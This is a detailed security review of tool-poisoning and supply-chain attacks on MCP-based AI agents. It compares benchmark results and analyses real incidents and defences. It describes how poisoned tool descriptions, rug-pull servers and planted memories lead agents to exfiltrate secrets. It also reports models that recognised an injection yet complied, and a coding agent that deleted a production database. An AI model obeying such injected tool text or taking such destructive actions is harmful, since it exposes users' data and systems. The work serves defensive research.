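Shaikh and Montaruli, whose study appeared in November 2026, had agents run tools instead of only proposing calls. They combined 18 models with eleven agent frameworks and, for comparison, a plain model interface with no framework. Each of these 216 pairings faced 45 attack scenarios, which makes 9,720 runs:

1. The agent connects to two servers. An honest one supplies five working tools, three for files and two for web requests. A malicious one supplies the poisoned tools.
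2. The agent also has access to a folder that contains a planted secret.
3. The researchers send a harmless request, such as a user might make.
4. They record every tool call. A separate web server plays the part of the attacker's computer and logs whatever reaches it.

A run counted as vulnerable if a request reached the test server or if the agent made a call that served the attack, such as one to read the planted file. The researchers excluded 237 runs that ended in errors and 268 that they had to skip. Of the remaining 9,215 runs, 2,113 (22.9%) were vulnerable.

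When the researchers reran the whole set, that overall rate moved by only 0.1 percentage points, and 93.5% of the individual results stayed the same. Counting every error as a failed attack would lower the rate to 22.4%, and counting them all as successful would raise it to 24.9%.

### How much of the 22.9% was theft

The evidence behind the 2,113 vulnerable runs varies in strength:

| What happened | Runs | Share of 9,215 |
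|---|---|---|
| The secret reached the test server | 255 | 2.8% |
| A request reached the test server without the secret | 487 | 5.3% |
| The agent made a call that served the attack, but nothing reached the test server | 1,371 | 14.9% |

Only 742 runs, or 8.1%, produced any contact with the test server. Most of the other 1,371 could not have produced contact, so they should not be counted as near misses. In 1,067 of them, the agent put the test server's address into a call to one of the malicious server's own tools, such as `send_data`. These tools were dummies that recorded the call and returned a canned answer. In another 290, the agent read the planted file, which involves no network traffic. In the last 14, the agent used a tool that the scenario had ruled out.

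A real attacker would supply a working tool, and would in any case receive the arguments of every call to their own server. The 2.8% is therefore a minimum for theft in these scenarios, while the 22.9% includes both theft and steps towards it. Shaikh and Montaruli do not report how many of the 1,067 dummy calls contained the secret, which would narrow the range between the two figures.

### Results by model, framework and attack

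The choice of model mattered far more than anything else in the study:

| Developer | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5: 0.4%; Opus 4.8: 1.5%; Sonnet 5: 1.9%; Haiku 4.5: 12.5%; Sonnet 4.5: 14.5% |
| Google | Gemma 3 27B: 4.1% |
| DeepSeek | R1: 3.6%; V3.2: 44.0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5: 12.4%; GPT-OSS-120B: 38.1% |
| Mistral | Large 2: 21.6%; Ministral 3 14B: 34.3%; Large 3: 43.7% |
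| Zhipu | GLM-5: 24.3% |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-Next-80B: 29.8% |
| Meta | Llama 4 Scout: 28.1%; Llama 4 Maverick: 44.1% |
| Amazon | Nova Pro: 49.7% |

Fable 5's figure comes from two successful attacks in 465 scored runs. Most of its unscored runs ended when the provider's content filter rejected the request before the model produced anything. Even if all of those had been successful attacks, its rate would be 13.5%.

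Nine of the twelve set-ups had attack success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%, differences small enough to be due to chance. One of the nine was the plain interface, at 25.3%, so the other eight, all frameworks, gave no measurable protection on average. AG2 (4.6%), Pydantic AI (16.6%) and smolagents (34.4%) fell outside this range because of design choices unrelated to tool poisoning.

Rates varied around these averages. For a typical model, the rate differed by about 10 points between the best and worst of the nine set-ups, and for Llama 4 Maverick by 36.5 points. Each of these figures is based on at most 45 runs, so part of the difference is noise. A rate measured in one framework may still not hold in another.

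The results by attack class need more caution. One scenario produces at most 216 runs, and the class totals imply that eleven of the fourteen classes contain only one scenario. The highest success rate was 51.9%, for "parameter binding", a class aimed at the arguments of a tool call. Instructions hidden in invisible characters never worked. Each of these rates comes from a single attack text. Ordinary tool poisoning, which succeeded 27.2% of the time, is the only class that was tested broadly, with 26 scenarios and 5,359 scored runs.

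Wording made a large difference within that class. Descriptions in Chinese or German that presented the theft as a compliance duty succeeded in 66.0% of runs. Shaikh and Montaruli take this as a sign that safety training is weaker in languages other than English. But these descriptions also claimed official authority, so the result does not isolate the effect of language.

### Earlier benchmarks

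The usual point of comparison is *MCPTox*, from August 2025. Wang and colleagues added one poisoned tool at a time to the tool lists of 45 real servers, which had 353 tools in total. They gave the model a harmless request and recorded the tool call it proposed without executing it.

The size of the benchmark is uncertain. The paper's text gives 1,348 test cases, and later work repeats that number, but the counts for its three attack patterns (224, 548 and 725) add up to 1,497. The paper lists 20 agents but tests only 16 models, because it counts four Qwen3 models twice, once with step-by-step reasoning and once without.

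The average success rate was 36.5%, ranging from 5.1% for Qwen3-14b without reasoning to 72.8% for OpenAI's o1-mini. Rules that changed one value in a requested call worked 46.7% of the time, compared with 26.7% for rules that added a harmful step to some other task. Models almost never refused outright. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, in under 3% of cases. When an attack failed, the model had usually ignored the text, but in 18.9% of failures it called the poisoned tool itself, which a different study might have scored as a success.

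*MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on 2,000 cases built from 12 types of attack. The benchmark ran real tools and then inspected the agent's workspace, for instance to see whether protected data had changed. The average attack success rate was 40.35%. The introduction gives a peak of 75.83%, but the highest model average in the results is 60.94%, for DeepSeek-V3.1.

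The most successful attack in that benchmark, at 76.5%, used a tool whose schema includes a field for information the tool does not need. In the paper's example, the field is for the name of the language model in use, and leaking that is much less harmful than leaking a private key. Instructions in tool descriptions succeeded 20.21% of the time, and tool results that impersonated the user succeeded 45.69% of the time.

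Individual models behind those averages showed opposite patterns. GPT-5 followed instructions in descriptions in 48.85% of cases and instructions from impersonated users in 0.33%. For GPT-4o-mini, the rates were 2.62% and 91.80%. The better route for an attacker therefore depends on the model, which may help to explain why smaller experiments disagree about whether descriptions or results are more effective.

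Yang and colleagues tested 17 attacks on Claude Desktop, Cursor and a host built on GPT-4.1, running each attack 15 times on each host. "Tool poisoning" succeeded every time on all three, but the term has a different meaning in their benchmark. They wrote a malicious tool's description to match the user's request closely and counted a success when the model preferred that tool. This is an attack on tool choice, so their 100% rate isn't comparable with the rates from *MCPTox*.

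In *When the Manual Lies* (2026), Liu, Tang and colleagues report the highest rates for tool poisoning in the usual sense. They ran 32 test cases five times each in a sandbox and looked for traces of the attack, such as a new file or a server log entry. Rates for the eight models, most of them from 2025, ranged from 72.3% for Qwen3 32B to 99.7% for GPT-4o. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) reports 22.6% for tool poisoning and 38.7% for multi-modal injection, which uses inputs such as images.

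| Study | Tested on | Did tools run? | Evidence of success | Rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 16 models in 20 settings | No | The model proposes the harmful call | 5.1% to 72.8% by model |
| Zhang and colleagues | 10 models | Yes | The state of the workspace | 19.7% to 60.9% by model |
| Yang and colleagues | 3 hosts | Yes | A language model's judgement | 0% to 100% by attack |
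| Liu and colleagues | 8 models | Yes | Traces in the sandbox | 72.3% to 99.7% by model |
| Shaikh and Montaruli | 18 models in 12 set-ups | Yes, apart from the dummies | Tool calls and the test server's log | 0.4% to 49.7% by model |

### One model, several rates

Some models appear in more than one study, which allows a rough check of whether a model's attack success rate in one study holds in another. The figures from Zhang and colleagues cover only instructions in tool descriptions, while those from Shaikh and Montaruli cover all 45 scenarios, some of which put the hostile text elsewhere, such as in a tool's result.

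| Model | Wang and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | Shaikh and Montaruli |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 61.8% | 2.6% | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.7% | 52.5% | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | – | 66.9% | 89.7% | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70.9% | – | 90.0% | 3.6% |

The wording of the attacks is part of the explanation. The tool descriptions in *MCPTox* state when the model should act and give a plausible reason. In Zhang and colleagues' example, a bare command to stop a certain process follows the tool's normal description. GPT-4o-mini may follow such commands only when they come with a reason, while Gemini 2.5 Flash apparently follows them without one.

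DeepSeek-R1's fall from 90.0% to 3.6% is the hardest result to interpret. It may reflect better security or only that the model seldom used tools in the later study. Shaikh and Montaruli did not measure how often agents completed the same tasks without an attack, so a low rate in their data could mean that a model resisted the attack or that it did little at all. The same doubt applies to Gemma 3 27B, but less to Claude Opus 4.8, which often refused explicitly. Lee and colleagues did measure this baseline in their browser study and found that agents completed most tasks when no hostile tool was present.

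### Are more capable models easier to poison?

Several of these papers conclude that more capable models are more vulnerable to tool poisoning. Their argument is that such models read tool descriptions more carefully and follow complicated instructions, including an attacker's, more reliably.

*MCPTox* offers two kinds of evidence. Turning on reasoning raised the success rate for all four Qwen3 models:

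| Qwen3 model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 8b | 14.0% | 41.8% |
| 14b | 5.1% | 27.1% |
| 32b | 23.7% | 58.5% |
| 235b | 17.2% | 50.6% |

This is good evidence about reasoning, because the model stays the same and only the reasoning setting changes. The evidence about size is weaker. Wang and colleagues point out that the 32b model was more vulnerable than the 8b one, but the 14b model was less vulnerable than the 8b, and the 235b less than the 32b. The pattern is no clearer across developers, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet had half the attack success rate of the much smaller Phi-4.

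Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.8 across the ten models between attack success rate and the share of user tasks completed under attack. Their attacks require the model to call tools, so a model that is bad at calling tools will fail at both the user's task and the attacker's. This explains why weak models look safe, but strong models are not necessarily unsafe. GPT-5 completed 84% of user tasks under attack, almost as many as DeepSeek-V3.1, but its attack success rate was 37%, compared with 61% for DeepSeek-V3.1.

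Liu and colleagues found that Qwen3 32B carried out only 15% of the attacks that involved running commands, which they attribute to the model's inability to follow instructions with several steps.

In the 2026 results, Mistral's models fit the claim, but Anthropic's contradict it. Mistral Large 3, with 675 billion parameters, had a higher attack success rate than the 14-billion-parameter Ministral 3 and twice the rate of its predecessor, Large 2. Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 had rates of 12.5% and 14.5%, while the newer Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 all stayed below 2%.

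Shaikh and Montaruli conclude that a developer's investment in safety training predicts resistance better than a model's size or age does. This is plausible, but they inferred that investment from the results instead of measuring it. Their data does rule out a general law that better models are easier to poison. Capability and vulnerability tended to go together in 2025 because a model has to be fairly capable to carry out a complicated attack, and few models had learned to distrust tool descriptions. The newest Claude models show that a model can be both capable and resistant.

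### Models that recognise the attack and comply

Claude Sonnet 5 followed the attacker's instructions in only 10 of 527 runs. In four of those ten, it identified the text as a prompt injection and then made the harmful call anyway. Gemini 2.5 Pro had done much the same in Li and Gao's earlier tests. Four runs are too few to estimate how common this is. A monitoring program that searches a model's messages for warnings has to check the tool calls as well, because it would otherwise record these runs as successful defences.

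Older models mostly resisted without any sign that they had recognized the attack. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted in 453 runs but refused explicitly in only 17 of them, whereas Opus 4.8 gave 223 explicit refusals in 530 runs. An explicit refusal is more reassuring than silence because it shows that the model noticed the attack.

Liu and colleagues report that some DeepSeek and Claude models carried out the poisoned instruction, then saw that the result conflicted with the user's request and tried to undo the damage, for example by restoring a deleted file. They give no rate for this behaviour. An agent could restore a deleted file if a copy exists, but it cannot recall data it has already sent.

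### Changes after approval

Benchmarks of rug pulls are few and weak. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) rates the coverage of changes after approval in existing benchmarks and papers as partial at best.

In Shaikh and Montaruli's study, every run was a single request, and the frameworks fetched the tool list at most once per session, so the agent would not have received a definition that changed midway. The poisoned description in their "dynamic registration" scenario only claims that a tool is registering itself, so the scenario does not test such changes despite its name. Its 3.8% success rate measures how often the agent accepted that claim.

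Yang and colleagues tested a server that behaved well at first and then tried to extract data. The attack worked in 14 of 15 runs on Claude Desktop and Cursor, and in 11 of 15 on the GPT-4.1 host. With so few runs, the difference between the hosts could easily be chance. In the recorded example, the user asks for the weather forecast for a file called README.md, whether or not it is a real city. Few users would make that request, and a model that complies is partly obeying the user.

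Attacks that change a tool's definition may not need a separate success rate for the model. A model that starts a new conversation after the change receives only the new text, so ordinary tool-poisoning rates should apply. Nobody has measured the rest of the system well, including how many hosts notice the change and how many users would reject it.

Liu and colleagues found that poisoning the description of an existing tool succeeded 95.2% of the time, compared with 82.8% for adding a new poisoned tool. They suggest that agents trust familiar tools, as people do. But they reset the sandbox before each test, so the agent had no history with either kind of tool. The wording of the two sets of attacks also differed, which might account for the gap.

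There has been one large test of tools whose behaviour changes while their definitions stay the same. In *TrustShiftProbe*, Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues (2026) built servers that return genuine results for a set number of calls and then return altered ones. They gave six models 360 tasks in finance, navigation, web browsing and code repositories. On average, 69.5% of the attacks succeeded, ranging from 60.2% for GPT-5 to 74.1% for GPT-4.1.

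They argue that the honest phase makes the agent less cautious. But they report no comparison with servers that were malicious from the first call, so the high rates could come entirely from the altered results. Some of the attacks are also nearly impossible to resist. Attacks in which the server stopped supplying data succeeded in 94% to 100% of runs, because a model cannot report data it never receives.

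### Long sessions and memory

Most benchmarks start each test from a clean context, but many users keep an assistant for months, and some assistants store notes about past work. Han (2026), in *Weighing the Envelope*, tested what happens when those notes are false. The agent had access to a malicious tool disguised as a system monitor:

| What the agent's context contained | Runs in which the agent went along with the attack |
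|---|---|
| No warning | 90.6% |
| A warning to inspect the tool's code before using it | 9.4% |
| The warning, and a planted memory that the user had already approved the tool | 61.7% |
| The warning, the planted memory, and a note that memories are unverified | 4.4% |

The planted memory undid most of the warning's effect. Han assumes an attacker who can write to the agent's memory, which is a demanding condition. A rug pull might work without that access. If a user approved a tool in June and the agent saved a note of the approval, that accurate note could still mislead the agent in July, after the tool had changed. Han did not test this case.

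### Attackers who adapt

Nearly all of these rates come from fixed texts written in advance. Shaikh and Montaruli based their scenarios on published techniques and acknowledge that some models' training data may have included similar attacks. A low rate could therefore reflect familiarity with well-known examples more than general resistance.

*MCPTox* tested a variant that placed a tag before the malicious instruction to mark it as important, much like the tag in Invariant Labs' original demonstration. The tag raised the success rate by two percentage points on average across all models, but for Claude 3.7 Sonnet it cut the success rate of attacks on call arguments from 47.7% to 6.4%. That model seems to have reacted to the tag itself, though the paper does not discuss this.

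A determined attacker would notice such a failure and rewrite the text, and *MCP-ITP* showed that language models can do this automatically. *A2M* (2026) extends this approach by using the full record of each test run, instead of only a score, to decide what to change in the malicious tool. The rates below 2% for the newest Claude models are averages over 45 fixed scenarios, so they give little indication of whether an attacker who can try thousands of variants would find one that works.

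### Harms other than data theft

Theft is easy to measure because a test server either receives the secret or doesn't. Shaikh and Montaruli measured only theft and the steps leading to it, and they note that this leaves out damage to data and loss of service. Guo and colleagues' toolkit includes attacks that add, change and delete files. Liu and colleagues measured several harms other than theft. Their attacks on files succeeded in 62% to 100% of runs, depending on the model, and their attempts to get past a safety check or gain extra privileges succeeded at least 98% of the time on seven of the eight models.

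False information may be the largest gap in defences. Claude Opus 4.8 had an attack success rate of 1.5% in Shaikh and Montaruli's study and 70.9% in Rostamzadeh and colleagues' study. Most attacks in the second study contain no instructions. The server returns the wrong share price, a reversed test result or genuine data about a different company, and the model passes this on. Training a model to ignore commands in tool results does not help against these attacks because there is no command to ignore.

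The second study is less favourable to Opus 4.8, even on theft. When the server made a sudden attempt to obtain secrets, it succeeded in only 5% to 11% of runs across the six models. When it collected them in small pieces over several calls, it succeeded in 54.8% of runs with Opus 4.8, the highest rate of the six, and in none with GPT-5. These figures come from a small number of runs. All the tasks in the study involved only reading data, so it does not show how agents would behave if a false result led to a payment or a change in live code.

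## Malicious tools and incidents found in use

Four kinds of evidence bear on whether criminals use these attacks, and news reports often mix them. In a demonstration, researchers build the hostile tool or text and attack their own set-up, as Invariant Labs did with the addition tool and GitHub's server. High success rates in a laboratory do not show that criminals use these attacks. A product flaw, such as CVE-2025-54136 in Cursor, is a weakness that an attacker could exploit, whether or not anyone has. A scan finds published tools that look suspicious. Attacks with victims are the strongest evidence of criminal use, but they are also the rarest.

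Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* (2026) reports on a white paper by the company Noma Security, which lists five dangerous combinations of abilities and attaches a "real incident" to each. In ContextCrush, hidden instructions in a documentation library lead Cursor to copy a developer's files into a GitHub issue. The article describes what the attacker gains but names no victim. In another case, which involved no attacker, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a production database with more than 1,200 executive records. The article also lists the hijacking of Amazon's Q extension among the cases that need no attacker, although somebody had submitted the malicious code change behind it.

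AIR's *Plugin4Shell* uses the phrase "supply-chain attack", but it describes a product flaw in four coding agents. The flaw is serious because it would let someone replace a trusted plugin with a malicious one.

### Suspicious descriptions in public registries

Li and Gao collected 67,057 servers from six registries in June and July 2025. Their scanner, MCPInspect, extracted tools from about 31,000 entries in four of the registries. These four only link to code stored elsewhere, nearly always on GitHub. Some entries were duplicates, because several registries may list the same project.

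The scanner searched tool descriptions for phrases similar to "ignore previous instruction", built from lists of synonyms, and for labels such as "important" that attract a model's attention. It flagged 18 servers, or roughly one in 1,700. Li and Gao read the flagged descriptions and did not identify any of the 18 as an attack on real users. Most were proof-of-concept servers, including one that teaches people about MCP attacks. Five others directed the model to call another tool, apparently without bad intent.

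One of the five was an email server. The description of its tool for listing emails included an instruction, marked as important, for the model to clear messages from the inbox with a second tool. Invariant Labs' poisoned addition tool had the same form, but the email server's developer was probably just trying to get the model to complete the task.

The scanner could have missed poisoned descriptions, so the low count does not show that they were almost absent. A description that presents theft as a routine security check, like the one in *MCPTox*, could avoid every phrase on the list. Li and Gao checked what the scanner flagged but did not estimate how much it missed. Because they scanned published source code, they also could not establish what a remote server was sending to its users.

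*Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance*, a 2025 study of 1,899 open-source servers by Hasan and colleagues, reports a much higher figure of 5.5%, the share of servers that an MCP-specific scanner flagged for tool poisoning. These are not necessarily attacks, since a flagged server may be a teaching example or a harmless tool with a forcefully worded description. The nearly hundredfold gap between the two studies is probably due more to their detectors and samples than to any real difference between the servers.

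Even the number of MCP servers is hard to establish. VirusTotal (2025), a malware-scanning service, searched GitHub for projects that used MCP-related keywords. Many were not servers, so it scored each project on its dependencies, code and configuration files, and counted 17,845 likely servers. Stricter or looser scoring would have changed that count and any percentage calculated from it.

Li and Gao found far more openings for future attacks than signs of current ones:

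- **Abandoned accounts.** Of 1,379 dead links in the registries, 212 pointed to deleted GitHub accounts whose names anyone could register again.
- **Renamed accounts.** Another 304 servers had moved to a new account name, and the old name was free. Someone who claimed it and recreated the project would receive the users who still followed the old link.
- **Leaked credentials.** Nine of the 5,659 sample configurations on the registry mcp.so contained a GitHub token, and five of these tokens still worked. An attacker could have used them to change a server's code. When Li and Gao checked again later, they found only one token, which had expired.
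- **Similar names.** On npm, they found 408 groups of MCP packages whose names differed only in an addition such as "-mcp" or "-mcp-server". Different developers maintained the packages in 80.6% of the groups.

The first three would allow a rug pull without the original developer's involvement. The registry entry would stay the same, but someone else would control the code behind it.

### OX Security's survey

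The largest recent survey comes from OX Security, which sells software-security products and so has a commercial interest in the problem. Between July and October 2026, it analysed 542,207 open-source components for its report *Plug and Pray*. According to Infosecurity Magazine, these came from npm, PyPI, MCP servers and agent skills. The total therefore includes more than MCP servers, and the percentages reported in the press are not shares of that total.

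| Finding | Figure | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection or tool poisoning | 22% | Flagged MCP servers |
| Code that runs on installation or import | 16% | Flagged MCP servers |
| Prompt injection or tool poisoning | 26% | Flagged skills |
| Code that runs on installation or import | 0% | Flagged skills |
| Instructions to send data out | 44% | Skills, apparently the flagged ones |
| OX could identify the source's owner | 70% | MCP servers, apparently the flagged ones |
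| Runs on the publisher's own infrastructure | 67% | MCP servers, apparently the flagged ones |
| Malicious in the first version OX observed | 82% | MCP servers, apparently the flagged ones |

Infosecurity Magazine states the base only for the first four rows. The 82% must also refer to flagged servers, because otherwise OX would be calling most of the MCP ecosystem malicious. The 70% and 67% probably have the same base. The article doesn't give the number of flagged servers, so readers can't work out from these figures how common poisoned servers are. The 22% with hostile text could be 22 servers out of 100 or 1,100 out of 5,000.

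Among the servers that OX flagged as suspicious, hostile text was somewhat more common than code that runs on installation, so a company that scans only for malicious code would miss the hostile text. The two categories account for at most 38% of flagged servers, and the article does not explain what was wrong with the rest.

OX found instructions to send data out in 44% of the skills, but prompt injection or tool poisoning in only 26%, so it cannot have treated every such instruction as an injection. This is reasonable, since a skill for posting reports to a company's chat has to tell the agent to send data there, but it means the 44% may include legitimate skills.

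### What the 82% means for rug pulls

If 82% of flagged servers were malicious in the first version OX saw, at most 18% turned malicious while OX was watching. This suggests that most attackers do not build trust first. Pinning would not help their victims, because the host would pin the malicious definition as the approved one. As OX points out, defenders also have no clean version for comparison.

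But 18% is not a reliable upper limit on rug pulls, because the first version OX observed may not have been the first one published. If a server had been harmless for a year and turned malicious in June 2026, it would count as malicious from the start if OX first looked at it in July.

A server can also include hostile text in its first version but not send it until later. A scanner that reads the source code would classify that version as malicious, but a user would experience a rug pull.

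The third reason is that OX could not inspect the running code of the 67% of servers hosted on publishers' own infrastructure. An outside scanner will notice a new definition if the server sends it the same text it sends users. Like a client, the scanner cannot detect a change in behaviour that leaves the definition and the answers the same. Such rug pulls are missing from both the 82% and the 18% because nobody flagged the servers.

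OX also found no vetting by marketplaces across 15,465 indexed servers, according to The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026). Some of the servers' addresses used expired domains, which a stranger could buy and use to answer requests meant for the original server. Others went through consumer tunnels, services that make a program on a private computer reachable from the internet.

In a separate test by OX Security, described on its website, nine of eleven marketplaces accepted a malicious server without review, and only GitHub's managed registry blocked it. The test shows that an attacker could easily list a malicious server, but it doesn't measure how many have done so.

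### The postmark-mcp package

In September 2025, a package called postmark-mcp began sending copies of its users' emails to its developer. Koi, the security company that discovered this, called the package the first malicious MCP server found in real use.

Postmark, a service that companies use to send email from their software, had published the code of an MCP server on GitHub but not on npm. Another developer copied the code, uploaded it to npm under the same name on 15 September, and released version 1.0.16 two days later (The Hacker News, 2025). That version added one line of code that blind-copied every email to an outside address.

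| Question | Answer | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| What changed? | One line that sent a blind copy of every email to the developer | Strong: the line was in the published package |
| In which version? | 1.0.16 | Strong: Koi, Postmark and a public malware database agree |
| Was Postmark involved? | No | Postmark's own statement |
| How many downloads? | 1,643 in total | A count of downloads, not of people |
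| How many organisations? | About 300 | A guess by Koi |
| How many emails? | 3,000 to 15,000 a day | A guess based on the previous guess |

OSV's database entry, *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), dates from 26 September and relies on Google's open-source security team. Postmark confirmed that the package had impersonated it and stolen emails, but did not say how many victims there were.

Koi's estimate assumes that 20% of 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, and that each of these 300 was an organisation sending 10 to 50 emails a day. This may overstate the number of organisations affected, because automated systems also download packages, one organisation may download a package many times, and some of the downloads were of the earlier, clean versions. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* repeats the figure of 300 organisations but derives it from 20%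 of 15,000 users, which would be 3,000.

By The Hacker News' dates, the 15 versions in which the package behaved well all came out within about two days. The package listing in ReversingLabs' *postmark-mcp* fits this, since it puts version 1.0.9 eleven days before the company's malware report. Accounts of the case often stress the 15 good versions, though, without this timing. Koi describes developers who had come to rely on the package every day, and warns that a tool can be legitimate for months before it becomes malicious. The copied name and the backdoor after two days fit a plan made in advance at least as well as Koi's speculation that the developer had money troubles or received an offer.

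The case combines impersonation with a rug pull. It involved no tool poisoning, because the model followed no hostile text. The model proposed an ordinary email, which the user may have approved, and the server's code then added the extra recipient. An approval prompt would therefore have shown only the intended recipient. If Koi is right that the new version changed only the line that adds the extra recipient, comparing tool definitions would not have revealed the change either.

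A user with the server set to "latest" could have installed version 1.0.15 one day and run version 1.0.16 the next without doing anything. The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi contacted them, but this did not remove it from machines where it was already installed.

A genuine publisher's package can also turn malicious. OSV's *MAL-2025-190909* lists three infected versions of the official MCP server from Postman, which makes API testing software and is unrelated to Postmark. The entry links them to Shai-Hulud, a worm that spread through npm packages in late 2025. Checking the publisher would not have caught these versions, though it would have exposed the fake Postmark server.

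### Fake servers that install malware

The clearest evidence that attackers received money comes from an operation that the security company Apiiro reported in late November 2026 and calls MIOU. The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026) describes two fake servers for the cryptocurrency exchanges Lighter and Aster, advertised as tools for checking a user's trading volume and eligibility for token giveaways.

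In Apiiro's test on a Windows machine, the attack ran as follows:

1. The user finds the project on GitHub, copies it and adds it to an agent such as Claude, Cursor or Cline.
2. The agent starts the server, which launches a hidden task.
3. About 18 seconds later, the task downloads an encrypted program and loads it into memory.
4. The malware steals data and watches the clipboard. When the user copies a cryptocurrency address, it substitutes one of the attackers' addresses.

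All of this happened before the agent's first tool call, so refusing every call would not have prevented it. The attack required only that the user approve the server, and it worked without a hostile tool description or the model's cooperation.

The 23 addresses built into the malware had received about $49,900 at 16 November prices, with the first payments in February. Apiiro excluded transfers between the attackers' own wallets. The payments are not proven losses, and Apiiro did not publish a number of victims. Still, they are stronger evidence of harm than Koi's estimate, because anyone can check them on a public ledger.

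The attackers made their projects look popular and active. Of 1,319 accounts that starred, copied or posted on the projects, 1,222 appeared to belong to a batch of fake accounts. A bot made all but 104 of the 26,511 recorded code changes. Their projects ranked first in 18 of 54 searches that a developer might plausibly run. Many users rely on stars and recent activity to choose between unfamiliar servers.

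In an earlier case in 2026, attackers used a copy of an MCP server for Oura, which makes health-tracking rings, to deliver StealC, a commercial data-stealing program. According to The Hacker News, earlier malicious servers of this kind came as registry packages or with a separate launcher. MIOU's servers ran directly from the copied project, which package scanners do not check.

### Deadbugz: a server that waits for the third call

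The Deadbugz campaign, which the security company Pillar Security reported on 12 August 2026, is much closer to the attacks that researchers have demonstrated. Fogel (2026) describes a remote server called productivity-suite with two tools, one for formatting text and one for summarising it. Both worked normally at first.

The server counted each client's tool calls and, after the third, changed the text it returned when asked for its tool list and prompt templates. The new text contained instructions to look for private keys, cloud credentials and other sensitive files, and to hide the search from the user. Pillar found this logic in the server's public source code, then confirmed it by sending harmless requests to the live server.

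This is a rug pull that delivers tool poisoning. It also reaches across servers, since the new text directed the agent to use tools that productivity-suite did not supply. The operator did not need to change any code after approval, because the hostile text was there from the start. In OX's terms, the server could count as malicious in its first version, even though every user would have approved a harmless definition.

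A scanner that connects once and reads the tool list would have found nothing. Daily scans might also have missed the change if each one looked like a new client and made fewer than three calls. A host that stored the approved definition and compared it with the new one would have detected the change. Fogel recommends that hosts do this and ask for approval again.

The attacker tried to spread the server through pull requests to other people's AI and developer projects. A single GitHub account submitted 23 of them in 74 minutes on 10 August:

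- Seventeen added the remote server to a project's MCP configuration.
- Four added an entry that would run a hidden file in the user's home folder. Such an entry does nothing unless the file is already there.
- Two tried to get the server into a directory or listing.

When Pillar reviewed the requests, the projects had closed 19 and four were still open. None had been merged through GitHub's normal process. In Deadbugz, someone deployed a working version of this attack against strangers, but Fogel reports no victims or stolen data.

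### How the cases compare

| Case | Mechanism | Did a model have to follow hostile text? | Evidence of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| postmark-mcp, September 2025 | Impersonation, then a rug pull in the package's code | No | Copied emails; number of victims unknown |
| Postman's server, late 2025 | Worm infected a genuine package | No | Three infected versions |
| Oura copy, early 2026 | Impersonation with ordinary malware | No | Malicious server in circulation |
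| Deadbugz, August 2026 | Rug pull that poisons tool definitions | Yes | None reported |
| MIOU, November 2026 | Fake tools with ordinary malware | No | About $49,900 received |

In the cases with evidence of harm, the attackers used malicious code, so defences against malicious packages would have stopped more of the known harm than defences against prompt injection. Code suits these attacks when the server runs on the user's machine, because it can take files directly and works every time, while a model may refuse injected instructions.

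The pattern may partly reflect what investigators can find. Malware leaves files on a disk, and stolen cryptocurrency leaves a public record, but a successful tool-shadowing attack may leave only a normal call to a trusted tool in the log. The absence of confirmed victims is therefore weak evidence that such attacks have never worked, though it suggests that they have not yet caused losses large enough to notice.

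### Malicious skills

Attackers have been more willing to use text in agent skills, which consist mainly of instructions. Unit 42, the research group at security company Palo Alto Networks, observes that containers and other technical limits often restrict conventional malware, whereas a malicious skill works through how the agent interprets language. The agent then acts with the access it already has.

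*Technical Report* (2026), a survey of the skill ecosystem, collected thousands of skills and defined eight categories of threat from a manual review of hundreds of them. Its scanner combines fixed rules with language models that assess a skill's text. The models can detect harmful instructions phrased in unfamiliar words, which Li and Gao's phrase lists could not, but their results still need checking.

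A scan by the security company Snyk found at least one security flaw in 1,467 skills, or 36.82% of those it examined, which implies a total of just under 4,000. Human reviewers confirmed 76 malicious payloads. The 36.82% includes careless practices, such as leaving an access key in the text, so it does not measure how many skills are malicious.

Straiker, another security vendor, reports that malicious skills published on the marketplace ClawHub emptied Solana cryptocurrency wallets. The skills stored the wallets' keys as plain text and sent payments through services the attackers controlled. The attackers also promoted the skills to other agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Straiker classifies about 5% of the ClawHub skills it analysed as overtly malicious or in a dangerous grey area. Because this figure combines both groups, the share of actual attacks is unclear.

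## Scanning, pinning and signing tool definitions

A host receives every tool definition before the model does, so its developers can check the text at that point. Researchers have proposed three kinds of check:

| Control | Question it answers | What the host needs |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning | Does this text look malicious? | Rules or a model that can recognise hostile text |
| Pinning | Has it changed since the user approved it? | A stored copy of the approved definition |
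| Signing | Who issued it? | The supplier's public key, from a source the host trusts |

Scanning, pinning and signing check independent properties of a tool definition. A poisoned definition that never changes and has its supplier's genuine signature passes the pinning and signature checks, and only a scan could catch it.

### What a simple scanner catches

Shaikh and Montaruli built a small scanner for their November 2026 study. It runs when a host first registers a tool and uses fixed rules rather than a language model. One rule looks for wording typical of commands to a model, another for encoded text, and a third for descriptions longer than 500 characters. They ran it on the 95 tool descriptions in their 45 attack scenarios and on 125 harmless descriptions from ten public servers, including GitHub's.

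| Rule | Attack scenarios rejected | Harmless descriptions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Command-like wording | 20 of 45 | 6 of 125 |
| Encoded text | 0 of 45 | 1 of 125 |
| Unusual length | 2 of 45 | 3 of 125 |
| Any of the three | 20 of 45 (44.4%) | 9 of 125 (7.2%) |

If the scanner had used only the wording rule and not the other two, it would have rejected the same 20 scenarios and flagged only six harmless descriptions.

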